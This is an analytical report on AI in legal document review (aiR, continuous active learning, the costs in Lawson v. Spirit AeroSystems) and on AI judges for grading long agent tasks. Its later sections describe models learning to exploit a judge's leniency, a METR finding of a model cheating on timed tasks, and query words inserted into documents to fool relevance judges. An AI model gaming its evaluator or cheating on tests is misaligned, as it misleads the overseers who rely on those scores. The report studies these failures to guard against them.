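Neither side knows how well aiR would perform on the full Mallinckrodt collection of 1.4 million documents. In the sample, aiR wrongly marked about 17% of the non-responsive documents as responsive. At that rate, in a collection of a million documents with 1% richness, it would select about 180,000 documents, of which 5% would be responsive. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the 45,004 documents weren't chosen at random and the rest of a collection usually contains more documents that are obviously irrelevant. But the two TAR teams in the 2011 comparison had far higher precision at similarly low richness, and nobody has shown that aiR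 can match them.

### What each side stands to gain

Relativity sells aiR. Its *Putting Gen AI to the Test* calls the Redgrave study independent and advertises the 98% reduction in review hours. Omrani and colleagues worked for Relativity or Redgrave Data, and they describe their test as part of developing a commercial product.

Redgrave LLP's business is advising on discovery. Keeling says in Bloomberg Government's *As AI Hits E-Discovery, Lawyers Go From Big Law to Boutique* that generative AI could outperform traditional TAR, and in Vanderbilt Law School's *GenAI and Its Implications on the Legal Field* that his group has created or tested applications of it, sometimes with vendors. A firm known for this expertise benefits if the tools work well. Cimplifi describes itself as a neutral participant, but it worked under the Redgrave team's supervision and sells reviews that use AI.

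Cormack and Grossman have the opposite interest, since they hold the patent on S-CAL and the trademark on CAL. They also ran S-CAL after the expert's answers were available, which gave them more freedom than Redgrave had to choose a favourable set-up. Their software derives from the public baseline they built for TREC, so another researcher with the data could check their half of the comparison. Outsiders can't repeat Redgrave's half because its instructions for aiR remain confidential. Redgrave deserves credit, though, for sharing its data with two likely critics.

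### New problems for validation

Lawyers can set the cutoff of a classifier like S-CAL wherever they want, but aiR sorts documents into only a few categories. In the Redgrave data, Cormack and Grossman found only two usable cutoffs. The stricter one included only documents that aiR had marked responsive or highly responsive. The other added marginal documents and those on which aiR had returned an error, and the 88% recall figure depends on including both groups. A party had no principled way to set a cutoff between the two.

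Omrani and colleagues had a similar problem in 2024 with GPT-4, whose 96% recall they called "arguably overkill", since courts generally accept 70% to 85%. They hoped to trade some of that recall for precision by adjusting the instructions. But rewording instructions has a much less predictable effect than moving a cutoff. Grossman, Cormack and Baron warn that small changes in wording can produce very different answers, and each new version needs a new test.

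Repeatability is less of a concern for runs on the same day than for runs months apart. Ahmadia and colleagues acknowledge that a language model may classify a few documents differently if lawyers run it twice, but say it is still more consistent than a human team when the software always takes the model's most likely answer. Changing the model can matter more. When Omrani and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with GPT-4 Turbo and kept the same prompting strategy, estimated recall fell from 96% to 89%, so the share of responsive documents missed nearly tripled. Ahmadia and colleagues treat a validation result as applying only to one model, one set of instructions and one collection, and advise lawyers to consider testing again if any of them changes.

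The model's explanations are weak evidence that its decisions are correct. A program can confirm that a quoted passage appears in the document, but not that the passage led to the classification or that the model understood it. Ahmadia and colleagues warn that explanations may not reflect how the model reached its answer and may make reviewers rely on the model too much. They recommend reading explanations to spot problems in the instructions, but not as a substitute for a sample.

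After his blind review, the Redgrave expert looked again at 151 documents that he had rejected and aiR had accepted, this time with aiR's explanations and quotations. He changed ten to responsive and, according to Cameron, moved another six to borderline. Keeling takes the ten as evidence that aiR can find what an expert has overlooked. Cameron replies that nobody knows whether the explanations were right or merely persuasive, because no second expert checked the changes.

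The second look also covered only documents where a change would favour aiR. Nobody asked the expert to reconsider documents he had accepted and aiR had rejected, or showed him the contract lawyers' reasons for accepting documents he had rejected. If the ten changes were correct, the sample contained at least 83 responsive documents, and the expert had originally missed 12% of them. aiR's recall would rise slightly, to 89%, and its precision would rise from 29% to 33%.

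Ahmadia and colleagues recommend a similar second look in ordinary validation, covering disagreements in both directions, with a log of every change. That is fairer, but reviewers still reconsider only the documents on which they disagree with the model, so every change brings them closer to the model's decisions. A validation report should therefore give both the blind and the revised results. Cameron proposes a better experiment, in which an independent expert judges whether the first expert corrected a mistake or made one after reading the model's reasons.

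Language models may also have been trained on information about a famous case. Cormack and Grossman note that the opioid litigation received so much press coverage that results from it may not carry over to an obscure dispute. The archive is also public, so a model's training data may include some of the documents. Grossman, Cormack and Baron had raised the same concern about older test collections, such as those that succeeded the Enron emails at TREC, and called for tests on new data.

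Prior knowledge can't explain all of the good results, since Omrani and colleagues found high recall in a private collection. But almost half of that collection was responsive, and the Redgrave documents were public. The evidence still lacks a blind comparison with S-CAL or CAL on a private collection in which only about 1% of documents are responsive.

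## What the delegation saved, and for whom

Keeling reports that generative AI review saves 98% of lawyers' hours, and Equivio estimated that predictive coding saves 80%. The client's bill falls by a smaller share, because reading time is only part of the bill and most of the hours saved are those of the lawyers with the lowest rates.

Delegating review can affect four separate quantities. Cost per document is the price of classifying one document. Cost per case is the whole bill for answering a request, including software, supervision and disputes. Total spending is what all litigants pay for review in a year. Expert attention is the time spent by the lawyers who know the case. One of these can fall while another rises. For example, if the cost per document halves but parties review three times as many documents, total spending rises by half.

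The evidence on all four is limited. Ahmadia and colleagues note that there is little public information on the cost of review by lawyers. Equivio's 80% was an estimate of what its software would have saved on documents lawyers had already reviewed. RAND adds that the saving depends heavily on the score at which the software counts a document as a potential match. The best itemised bill comes from a lawsuit in Kansas.

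### The bill in *Lawson*

Larry Lawson, a former chief executive of the aircraft-parts maker Spirit AeroSystems, sued the company for $39 million to $53 million in retirement pay. Spirit had stopped paying him because it thought his consulting work involving another company, Arconic, broke a non-compete agreement. Lawson wanted documents showing whether the two companies were in the same business. The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas recounts in *Lawson v. Spirit Aerosystems, Inc* (2020) that he chose ten employees' files and at first proposed 803 search terms. A narrower list still matched about 322,000 documents, and samples suggested that only 5% were responsive. Spirit had already spent about $139,000 on sampling and wanted to stop, but Lawson insisted on technology-assisted review (TAR).

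Spirit's supplier used continuous active learning (CAL). Contract lawyers read 76,802 of the 322,524 documents, and lawyers from two firms checked the responsive ones. Spirit claimed $791,700.

| Item | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Contract lawyers' review team | $216,252 | 27% |
| Processing, hosting and production | $171,999 | 22% |
| Supplier's project management | $67,022 | 8% |
| Law firms' work on the TAR review | $225,658 | 29% |
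| Law firms' work on the list of privileged documents | $42,481 | 5% |
| Law firms' work on related motions | $68,288 | 9% |

The cost per document depends on which costs and which documents one counts. The contract lawyers' first reading cost $2.24 for each document they read. The whole bill comes to $2.45 for each document in the collection, $10.31 for each one the contract lawyers read, and about $87 for each of the 9,128 responsive documents that Spirit produced.

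The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas calculated that the first reading took 2,970.5 hours, at about 26 documents an hour. At that pace, reading the whole collection would have taken nearly 12,500 hours. CAL therefore removed about 76% of the first-pass hours, close to Equivio's estimate, and saved about $550,000 at the same hourly rates. With other costs unchanged, reading every document would have brought the total bill to about $1.34 million, so CAL reduced the bill by only about 41%. Even 41% may be too high, because reviewers can often reject obviously irrelevant documents faster than 26 an hour.

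CAL saved much less of the experts' time. The two law firms spent about 650 hours on second-level review and related work, and another 106 on planning and supervision. Someone would have had to check the responsive documents no matter how the first reviewers found them. The firms' work on the TAR review cost slightly more than the entire contract team, although the contract lawyers' first reading alone took nearly four times as many hours.

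Magistrate Judge Angel Mitchell made Lawson, not Spirit, pay for the review because he had pursued it after it became disproportionate. Only 3.3% of the documents turned out to be responsive, and she thought even those added little relevant information to what Spirit had already produced. She awarded Spirit $754,029, plus the reasonable cost of arguing about the amount. Consilio's *Pursuit of Overbroad Discovery Leads to Cost Shifting of Almost $850,000* gives the approximate total. A U.S. district judge in Kansas upheld the decision to shift the costs. Elliott, the investment group that had hired Lawson as a consultant, was funding his lawsuit, so it may have paid.

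Lawson's requests also show how a party behaves when it expects its opponent to pay. Spirit had planned to stop at 65% recall but continued to 85% after Lawson objected. He then asked for the remaining documents too. Mitchell refused, partly because Lawson wouldn't pay for reviewing them.

### What a price per document leaves out

Language Log's *Legal automation* (2011) quotes a *New York Times* comparison from the same year, meant to show how cheap discovery was becoming. In 1978, television studios spent more than $2.2 million examining six million documents for an antitrust case. In January 2011, a supplier helped analyse 1.5 million documents for less than $100,000. The cost per document fell from about 37 cents to less than seven, before adjusting for inflation. But the 1978 figure includes months of work by lawyers and paralegals, while the 2011 figure is one supplier's charge. Spirit's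 whole bill came to $2.45 a document, more than the studios spent per document even after adjusting for inflation.

Current prices for generative AI review should be read with the same caution. *Summer 2026 eDiscovery Pricing Survey* (Robinson, 2026) received 47 responses, nearly half of them from law firms. Of the 23 respondents who priced both generative AI review and on-site review by lawyers, 18 put AI review in a lower price band and none put it in a higher one. In three of the other responses the two bands met at 50 cents a document, and the remaining two couldn't be ranked.

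These answers are self-reported rather than taken from invoices, and some may describe terms that respondents had only seen elsewhere. Robinson runs the survey's publisher, ComplexDiscovery, and is also chief marketing officer of HaystackID, which sells AI-assisted review. Some respondents are affiliated with one of these companies. The sample is also shrinking. EDRM, which conducts the survey with ComplexDiscovery, counted 70 respondents in summer 2025. The survey is reasonable evidence that suppliers quote less for a language model's decision than for a lawyer's, but it is not good evidence of how much a client saves.

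A price per document can leave out human quality checks and the handling of files the software can't process. It also doesn't show how many documents the client pays for, so a much lower price per document can save almost nothing if the alternative is CAL. In *Lawson*, the contract lawyers charged about $172,000 to read the quarter of the collection that CAL had selected. A language model that classified the entire collection at 50 cents a document would have cost about $161,000, and above 53 cents it would have cost more than the contract lawyers.

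These prices also don't show how often lawyers use the technology. None of the eight companies RAND studied used predictive coding for review, while Keeling and his co-authors, who are discovery specialists, used it in almost all their matters. ComplexDiscovery's *A Complete Analysis of the Winter 2026 eDiscovery Pricing Survey*, based on 53 responses, describes a market split between early adopters of generative AI review and everyone else. None of these sources gives the share of lawsuits in which parties use either method.

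### Whether cheaper review led to more review

Review's share of discovery spending seems to have fallen. ComplexDiscovery's *Market Intelligence* puts it at 73% in 2012 and 62% in 2025, and forecasts 52% for 2030. It attributes the decline largely to AI, and notes that collection has become harder because evidence is now spread across phones, chat services and other sources.

The first two figures measure different things. The 73% is RAND's median for eight companies' cases, while the 62% comes from ComplexDiscovery's model of the world market, which combines other organisations' estimates. A falling share also doesn't prove that review became cheaper. Suppose review costs $73 and everything else costs $27. If review stays at $73 and the other costs rise to about $45, review's share drops to 62%.

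In the same model, spending on review rises in dollar terms, from an estimated $12.16 billion in 2025 to a forecast $14.60 billion in 2030 (ComplexDiscovery, *Complete look*). RAND had hoped to bring the cost of review down to that of processing, but by the 2025 estimates review still costs about three times as much.

Rising spending and falling prices would imply that parties are reviewing more documents. This is plausible because ComplexDiscovery expects the world's data to grow about 4.5-fold between 2025 and 2030. But most of that data will never become part of a lawsuit, and the model doesn't count the documents that lawyers or software review. Spending could also rise because of higher hourly rates or more lawsuits.

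Some of the savings will probably go into larger reviews. An essay on legal services from AI as Normal Technology, reposted by traeai, argues that litigants are in an arms race, and that although digitisation could have made discovery cheaper, lawyers used the growing number of documents to raise their opponents' costs. *Lawson* fits this argument fairly well, because when search terms failed, TAR let Lawson keep pursuing a collection that Spirit wanted to abandon. The $550,000 saving assumes that lawyers would otherwise have read all 322,524 documents. If Spirit would instead have kept choosing files by interviewing employees, TAR added most of the $791,700 to its costs.

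One case can't show how common this is, and judges can limit it, as Mitchell did in *Lawson* and Beeler did in *Schulte*.

### The lawyers who did the reading

The 2011 *New York Times* article also included a forecast that, after the shift from manual to electronic discovery, one lawyer would be enough for work that had once required 500. The newest software might then halve the number of lawyers again. *Lawyers Face Displacement By Computers At Fraction Of Cost* (Recht, 2011) reproduces this forecast.

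Nothing in *Lawson* comes close to that. The ten employees' files held 1.8 million documents. Removing duplicates, applying search terms and using CAL reduced these to the 76,802 that contract lawyers read. Each lawyer therefore did the first-pass reading that would have taken about 23 lawyers without any of these tools. Seventeen contract lawyers still worked on the review. Even in the Redgrave study, lawyers' hours fell by a factor of only about 62, and that figure assumes nobody reads the documents the language model selects.

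Junior associates were losing document review work before courts approved TAR. Litigation and Trial's *The Scary New World of E-Discovery* (2011) describes large firms giving it to contract lawyers, who cost at most half as much as associates, while charging clients almost the same. Some corporate clients sent the work to India instead. Language Log attributed the shortage of jobs for young lawyers in 2011 mainly to the recession, with discovery software at most a minor cause.

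Hourly rates are the closest thing to labour data for contract lawyers. Mitchell's order cites a 2011 article that put the cost of staffing a review at $40 to $65 an hour, with a midpoint of $52.50. In 2019 most of the reviewers in *Lawson* billed at $55, slightly below that midpoint after inflation. Lawson's own expert thought $40 to $50 was more typical in Nashville, where the reviewers worked. These figures support RAND's forecast that rates had little further to fall.

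Hourly rates don't show how many people still had document review work. If many lawyers are willing to review documents at about $50 an hour, demand could fall a long way without much effect on the rate. Reading the whole collection would have given Spirit's contract lawyers about 9,500 more hours of work, but they lost that work only if Spirit would otherwise have paid for it.

The evidence on associates is indirect too. The Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession's *Essay 04 · Competition* describes law firms recruiting students before they have taken their first exams, while large consulting firms cut their graduate intake. That is hard to reconcile with the law firms replacing young lawyers en masse, but it is weak evidence about contract lawyers or paralegals. The 500-to-one forecast looks badly exaggerated, though a substantial fall in review jobs remains possible.

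Some of the money has probably moved from people to software suppliers. ComplexDiscovery forecasts that software's share of discovery spending will rise from 34% in 2025 to 39% in 2030, partly because clients increasingly pay a subscription or usage fee for work they once bought by the hour. It expects spending on services to grow too, but more slowly.

### Costs that don't shrink with the case

Training the review software and judging a validation sample take about as long for 10,000 documents as for a million. RAND listed doubts about small document sets among the reasons litigants were avoiding predictive coding.

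The experts in *Lawson* disagreed about the cost of labeling training documents. Lawson's supplier said a two-stage tool trained on 12,000 documents would have been cheaper than CAL. Spirit's supplier replied that outside counsel would have to label those documents. At $400 an hour and 50 documents an hour, that would cost $96,000. Contract lawyers at $55 an hour could have done it for $13,200. The higher figure applies only if senior lawyers must train the software, and Cormack and Grossman's 2014 experiment gives little support for that view.

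A senior lawyer's time is better spent on validation, because the lawyer's judgments set the standard. Under the Broiler Chicken protocol, an expert reads 3,000 documents, which costs $24,000 at $8 each. The table adds this to the cost of the first reading, using two figures from *Lawson*: $2.24 per document read, and 24% of the collection read under CAL.

| Documents in the collection | Reading everything | CAL and validation | Change in cost |
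|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $22,400 | $29,400 | 31% more |
| 100,000 | $224,000 | $77,800 | 65% less |
| 1,000,000 | $2,240,000 | $561,600 | 75% less |

On these assumptions, CAL starts to save money at about 14,000 documents. A party in a small case could read a smaller sample, but the recall estimate would be less certain. The table also assumes that nobody validates the manual review. If courts required the same sample for both methods, as the Broiler Chicken order did, validation would add the same expense to each, though that expense would still be large for a small case.

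Lawyers spent 18 hours on the generative AI review in the Redgrave study, which would cost $7,200 at $400 an hour. That is a trivial sum in a case with a million documents, but in a case with 10,000 it is about a third of the cost of having contract lawyers read them all.

Disputes are the least predictable expense. Spirit claimed about $68,000 for motions connected with the review and another $83,000 for the argument over how much Lawson should pay. The total of about $151,000 was close to the $172,000 it paid contract lawyers for the first reading.

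## How AI feedback on long tasks is produced and checked

The contract lawyers in *Lawson* took a little over two minutes to judge each document. Judging finished professional work takes much longer. In OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which tests AI models on tasks from 44 occupations, experts needed over an hour on average to compare a model's work with a professional's. OpenAI based its results on nine comparisons per model for each of 220 tasks. At an hour each, those 1,980 comparisons would take one person about a year, and every new model needs its own set. An AI judge, usually a language model, can make the same comparisons much faster and at lower cost.

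### From finished work to a score

Suppose an agent (an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, for example by running programs or tapping buttons on a phone) has written a market report. The judge receives the original request, the report and perhaps a record of the agent's steps. It also receives a standard, which may be a rubric listing specific requirements or a set of more general principles. It returns a pass or fail on each requirement, an overall score, or a preference between two reports. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, writes this as

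*ŷ* = *J*(*x*, *C*)

where *x* is the work, *C* is everything else the judge receives, and *ŷ* is the verdict. Some newer judges also carry out checks of their own before they answer. The GDPval grader, for instance, can run Python programs.

Developers average the verdicts over many tasks to evaluate a system. They can also train a system by using each verdict as a reward in reinforcement learning, which makes the system more likely to repeat whatever the judge accepted. In *ParaAgent* (2026), for example, a language model labels an agent's answers "yes", "partial" or "no" for quality, faithfulness and usefulness, and training treats "partial" the same as "no".

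In 2022 Anthropic introduced constitutional AI, in which a model learns partly from choices between answers that an AI system makes using a written list of principles. In 2023 Google researchers reported that reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) worked about as well as training on human preferences for tasks such as summarising text. Developers have since extended the method to longer work. OpenAI, for instance, had GPT-5 pick the best of four attempts at each GDPval task.

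### Agreement with experts on professional work

OpenAI trained an automated grader, based on GPT-5, to compare GDPval work the way its experts did. The tasks took professionals seven hours on average, though *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) gives a median of 2.34 hours for the 220 public tasks. Both figures can be right, because a few tasks take weeks and raise the average above the median.

The experts ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work. A comparison scored 1 if the expert preferred the model's work, 0 if they preferred the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement between two scores is one minus the difference between them. Agreement was 65.7% between the grader and experts, and 70.8% between experts.

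The five-point gap looks small partly because the experts disagreed so often. A grader that always answered "tie" would score at least 50%. Suppose there are no ties, each comparison has a right answer, and experts make mistakes independently. Two experts who are each right 82% of the time would then agree about 71% of the time. A grader that agreed with them 66% of the time would be right only about 74% of the time and would make nearly 50% more mistakes than an expert.

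The grader was also less reliable on OpenAI's own capable models, where OpenAI most needed it. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with evidence that language models often favour their own answers. Agreement with experts was highest for weak models, whose work is easy to tell from a professional's. The agreement figures leave out 12 of the 220 tasks, such as those that required internet access, because the grader couldn't judge them reliably. OpenAI still recommends comparison by experts and doesn't consider the grader a full substitute.

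A rubric divides one long judgment into many short ones. *PaperBench* (2025), which tests whether AI agents can reproduce machine-learning research, estimates that grading a single attempt can take an expert tens of hours. Its rubrics divide each paper into individual requirements, and an AI judge decides whether an attempt meets each one. To test the judge, the researchers graded partial reproductions of five papers by hand. Measured against those grades, a judge based on OpenAI's o3-mini had an F1 score of 0.83. It cost $66 a paper, while twenty hours of an expert's time at $100 an hour would cost $2,000.

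F1 combines precision (*P*) and recall (*R*) as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). This basic form doesn't show whether a judge is generous or strict. Suppose an attempt meets half of its requirements. A judge with 75% precision and 93% recall has an F1 of 0.83 and would credit the attempt with 62% of the requirements. If the two figures were reversed, F1 would be the same, but the attempt would get only 40%. The researchers wrote the five test reproductions from scratch or adapted them from the original code, so these cases are weaker evidence about work by agents, especially agents trained to satisfy the judge.

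### Agreement on agent runs

Researchers testing agents that operate phones had often used whatever judge came with a test, without checking it. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) examines such judges on 931 runs by four models, taken from six existing tests. A judge has to interpret screenshots, lists of on-screen elements and the agent's actions. The study reports that a judge that is wrong on 10% to 15% of runs can substantially change how agents rank. For example, if one agent succeeds in 50% of its runs and another in 45%, a judge that mistakenly accepts 15% of the second agent's failures and makes no other mistakes would give the second agent a score of about 53%, putting it ahead. The study also found that the quality of the judge used in training affected how well the trained agents performed.

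The highest agreement comes from *iPrefBench* (2026), which tests whether phone agents complete tasks the way a particular user would want. Across 100 runs, a language model and a human annotator agreed on 95.7% of individual rubric criteria and 97.0% of verdicts on whether the agent had succeeded. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree, was 0.89 for the criteria and 0.94 for success. For the criteria, 95.7% agreement and a kappa of 0.89 imply that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 61%.

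Two annotators each judged half of the runs, so the test did not measure agreement between people. Gemini 3.7 Flash also judged the runs and agreed with the first model on 95.9% of the criteria, but two language models can make the same mistake.

Agreement was lower for the judge in *ParaAgent*, whose verdicts served as a training reward. Across 100 runs, it matched human labels on 89% of verdicts about quality, 83% about faithfulness and 81% about usefulness. The paper concludes that the reward is reliable, but its reliability depends on the kind of mistakes the judge makes. Scattered errors mostly slow training down, but if the judge consistently accepts a certain kind of useless answer, training will produce more of those answers.

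These figures range from 66% to 97%, probably because the judges answered different questions. People can check whether an agent completed a defined action more easily than they can decide which of two reports is better. Tasks on a phone also usually take a person minutes, so the *iPrefBench* result is weak evidence about work that takes hours. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) gives judges a harder problem, using runs of up to hundreds of steps on a computer. For each step, the judge must determine which part of the task the agent was working on, whether that part was feasible at that point and whether the agent made progress, which it can't do from the final result alone.

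### Language models as judges of relevance

Research on search engines offers the closest parallel to document review. In *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024) used a language-model tool called UMBRELA to judge the results of 77 entries from 19 teams at TREC 2024. The entries ranked in nearly the same order under UMBRELA's labels as under human labels. The researchers concluded that the tool's judgments could replace fully manual ones for measuring an entry's performance.

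Labels can rank search engines in the right order even if many individual labels are wrong. If a judge is equally generous to every engine, all the scores rise and the best engine still comes first. In *Judging the Judges*, Rahmani, Siro and colleagues (2025) examined 42 sets of machine labels, most of them from eight research teams, and found that many sets preserved the order of the engines but differed in how high they scored them.

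Language-model judges are often too generous when they have little guidance. In *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments*, Keller, Fröbe and colleagues (2026) had four language models judge documents from two TREC collections, first with only the search query and then with a fuller description and written criteria for relevance. The same models also wrote the descriptions and criteria.

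| Judge and instructions | Judged relevant, 2019 collection | Judged relevant, 2020 collection |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, query only | 71% | 63% |
| Language models, query with description and criteria | 60% | 51% |
| Human assessors | 44% | 32% |

Written criteria removed about two-fifths of the excess. Newer models don't always err in this direction, though. In *LLMs as Assessors*, Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026) found that some models accepted too many Wikipedia articles, while larger and more modern ones were too strict. The researchers also asked the models to mark the relevant passages, as human assessors had done. The models had trouble when only a small part of a long article was relevant, which is a worrying weakness for judging long reports.

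The wording of a document can mislead an AI judge too. In *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2024) inserted the words of a search query into random or irrelevant passages, and many models became more likely to label them relevant. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. Some of them agreed with human assessors about as well as people agree with one another, so overall agreement was a poor indicator of this problem. The models' "not relevant" labels were more reliable than their "relevant" ones. With the simplest instructions, GPT-4's "not relevant" labels were right 92% of the time and its "relevant" labels only 56%.

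In *NORMASTCU*, Fernandes, Castro and colleagues (2026) tested three models on legal documents from Brazil's federal audit court. Four of the court's auditors judged 812 pairs of queries and documents. The models scored documents too high, and their agreement with the auditors reached a kappa of only 0.32 to 0.53. The models' labels usually ranked 15 search systems in nearly the right order on measures that reward placing relevant documents near the top. The labels were less reliable for precision and recall, the measures lawyers use, and Fernandes and colleagues advise against using them for those measures.

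Fernandes and colleagues also describe two earlier Portuguese collections that show why experts should judge documents without seeing the model's scores. In one, an expert reviewed scores that a language model had already assigned and agreed with all of them. In the other, researchers made their own judgments on a sample of the machine-labelled documents, and kappa was only 0.31. The collections differ in other ways, but the first expert probably deferred somewhat to the model.

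### The objection of circularity

Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, dispute the conclusion of Upadhyay and colleagues. They argue that judging relevance and ranking search results are the same task, so a search engine can use the judge itself, or something close to it, to choose its results. The engine's score then measures only the judge's agreement with itself.

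Clarke's team had entered TREC 2024 with a system built to exploit this. It collected results from 15 preliminary searches and ranked them by GPT-4o's judgments. The entry came fifth by UMBRELA's labels and 28th by human labels. People had judged only 27 queries, so some of that difference could be due to chance.

Clarke and Dietz then simulated every team using UMBRELA to reorder its results. They compared the system rankings produced by UMBRELA's labels and by human labels using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Among the top 60 systems, τ fell from 0.84 to 0.63. Among the top five it was −0.40, so the rankings disagreed on the order of most pairs. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 by UMBRELA's labels, but only 0.68 to 0.72 by human ones.

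Upadhyay and colleagues don't appear to have published a direct reply, but Clarke and Dietz's own results offer one answer to the objection. Reordering with UMBRELA consistently improved the systems according to human labels too, so the judge still helped build better search engines after it had stopped being useful for measuring them. This matters for AI feedback because developers use judges both to provide training rewards and to check whether the training worked, and a judge that provides good rewards can still be a bad check.

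*Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) notes that many researchers had warned about circularity but few had tested it. The study took programs built to reorder search results and used them as relevance judges, and they did better than UMBRELA in about 40% to 50% of cases. This supports Clarke and Dietz's claim that reordering results and judging their relevance are the same task. Keller and colleagues found no evidence that models favoured relevance criteria they had written themselves, but judging results they had selected is a different situation. Using separate models for training and evaluation should help if they make different mistakes. Keller and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models agreed closely with one another, so the benefit may be limited.

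### Correcting a judge with a human sample

Prediction-powered inference is one statistical method in which a small sample of human judgments can correct the average of a much larger set of machine judgments. For example, an AI judge might pass 70% of 10,000 agent runs, and an expert might then grade a random sample of 200 of them without seeing the judge's verdicts.

| | Judge passed | Judge failed | Total |
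|---|---|---|---|
| Expert passed | 112 | 6 | 118 |
| Expert failed | 30 | 52 | 82 |
| Total | 142 | 58 | 200 |

In this sample, the judge passed 24 more runs than the expert, or 12% of the 200. The method subtracts that excess from the judge's average over all the runs:

estimated success rate = 70% − 12% = 58%

The uncertainty comes almost entirely from the human sample. If *V*(*d*) is the variance of the difference between the expert's verdict and the judge's, and *V*(*J*) is the variance of the judge's verdicts, then

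margin ≈ 1.96 × √(*V*(*d*)/200 + *V*(*J*)/10,000)

Combining the expert's 200 grades with the judge's verdicts gives a margin of 5.7 percentage points. The expert's grades alone would have given an estimate of 59% with a margin of 6.8 points, and the expert would have needed about 285 grades to reach 5.7 points without the judge. The judge therefore saved about 30% of the expert's work. A refined version of the method, which gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they match the expert's poorly, would save about 40% here.

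Without correction, the judge's 70% would have had a margin of error of less than one point, even though it is 12 points too high. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proves that an uncorrected average is biased unless the judge is perfect. A judge that passes some bad runs and fails some good ones overrates poor systems and underrates very good ones. The judge in this example passes 37% of bad runs and fails 5% of good ones, so it overrates any system whose true success rate is below about 88%.

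Another correction uses those two error rates directly. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates a judge's true positive rate (TPR), the share of good work it passes, and its false positive rate (FPR), the share of bad work it passes, from a small set of human labels. The judge's pass rate should then equal

FPR + (TPR − FPR) × true success rate

Solving this for the example gives a true success rate of 57%, close to the other estimate.

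Either correction can fail when developers apply it to a different system. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that comparing two models is more fragile than scoring one, because the judge may make different mistakes about each. If the judge overrates an old model by 12 points and a new one by 20, subtracting 12 from both makes the new model look 8 points better than it is. The safest solution is to have people grade a new sample of each model's outputs.

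For long tasks, even this small sample takes many hours to grade. If each grade takes 20 hours, as it might for a PaperBench attempt, 200 grades take 4,000 hours. The result also depends on who does the grading, and GDPval's experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time. The correction can fix an evaluation's average, but it doesn't identify which of the 10,000 verdicts were wrong, so it can't fix the individual rewards used in training.

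### The limit on label savings

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if a judge is no more accurate than the system it judges, no correction method can more than halve the number of human labels needed for an unbiased estimate of a given precision.

For example, suppose a system succeeds on 90% of tasks and the judge's verdicts are also right 90% of the time. The judge is most helpful if it catches every failure, so that its only mistakes are rejections of good work. It then rejects 20% of the work, and only half of what it rejects has really failed. When the judge has scored a very large number of tasks, the share of human labels saved is the square of the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the expert's, which here is 44%. As both rates rise together toward 100%, the saving approaches 50%.

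The limit matters most for the newest systems, since a developer testing its best model may have no better model to use as the judge. It doesn't apply when judging is easier than doing the task, as it may be when the judge has a detailed rubric or a correct solution to compare with. In the example of 10,000 runs, the judge was right 82% of the time and the system succeeded only about 58% of the time, so the limit didn't apply, but the saving was still only about 40%. In experiments, Dorner and colleagues found that savings were even smaller than the theoretical limit.

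An AI judge can still be useful for training even if it barely reduces the number of expert labels needed for evaluation. Training may require many thousands of verdicts, far more than experts could supply, and developers may accept some bias in those verdicts. But they then need an independent way to check whether the trained system has improved.

### Systems that exploit the scorer

Training reinforces whatever raises the score. If a judge tends to accept long reports or confident claims of success, a system can learn to produce them whether or not the work is good, even if nobody intends this. Clarke and Dietz expect well-meaning researchers to undermine evaluations by accident as they build language models into their search engines. They cite Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

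Exploitation also makes old human samples misleading. Before training, experts may have found that a judge passed 5% of bad work. Training then favours the kinds of bad work that the judge passes, so the error rate may be much higher afterwards, even as the judge's scores keep rising. Developers can detect this by having experts grade new work at intervals during training, without seeing the judge's scores.

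Keeping the judge's instructions secret is a weak defence against exploitation, though it may help. Clarke and Dietz argue that a team could approximate an undisclosed judge closely enough to exploit it. Each reward also gives a system in training information about the judge. *Insider Knowledge* (2026) investigates how much search systems can gain from knowing how researchers will evaluate them.

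AI systems may also exploit tests that don't rely on an AI judge's opinion, by finding a way to pass without doing the task. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026 METR found that one model's estimated time horizon varied widely depending on how METR scored runs in which the model had cheated. Counting those runs as successes credits the model with work it didn't do, but the model might have completed some of the tasks honestly, so counting all the runs as failures may understate its ability.

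## Whether the legal precedent supports AI feedback on long tasks

Courts accepted document review software despite its mistakes because people made mistakes too and a sample could show how many. The argument for treating that history as a precedent for AI feedback is roughly as follows.

1. Expert judgment is the main cost of the work.
2. The fair comparison for a machine is ordinary human practice, not perfection.
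3. A person who judges a random sample blind can reveal the machine's errors at a bearable cost.
4. The things the machine judges don't adapt to it.
5. Someone with an opposed interest can challenge the result.
6. An error stays within one case.

Therefore an AI judge can replace most human judgments of long tasks, provided people keep judging a sample.

Nobody appears to have published this argument. The version here combines reasons that judges and researchers gave for accepting TAR with conditions that usually held in lawsuits by default. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest published debate, which is about whether language models can replace the people who judge the relevance of search results.

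### 1. Expert judgment is the main cost

This was largely true in law. Review accounted for about 73% of the cost in the typical case RAND studied. In *Lawson*, the contract lawyers' team and the law firms' work on the TAR review made up 56% of the bill.

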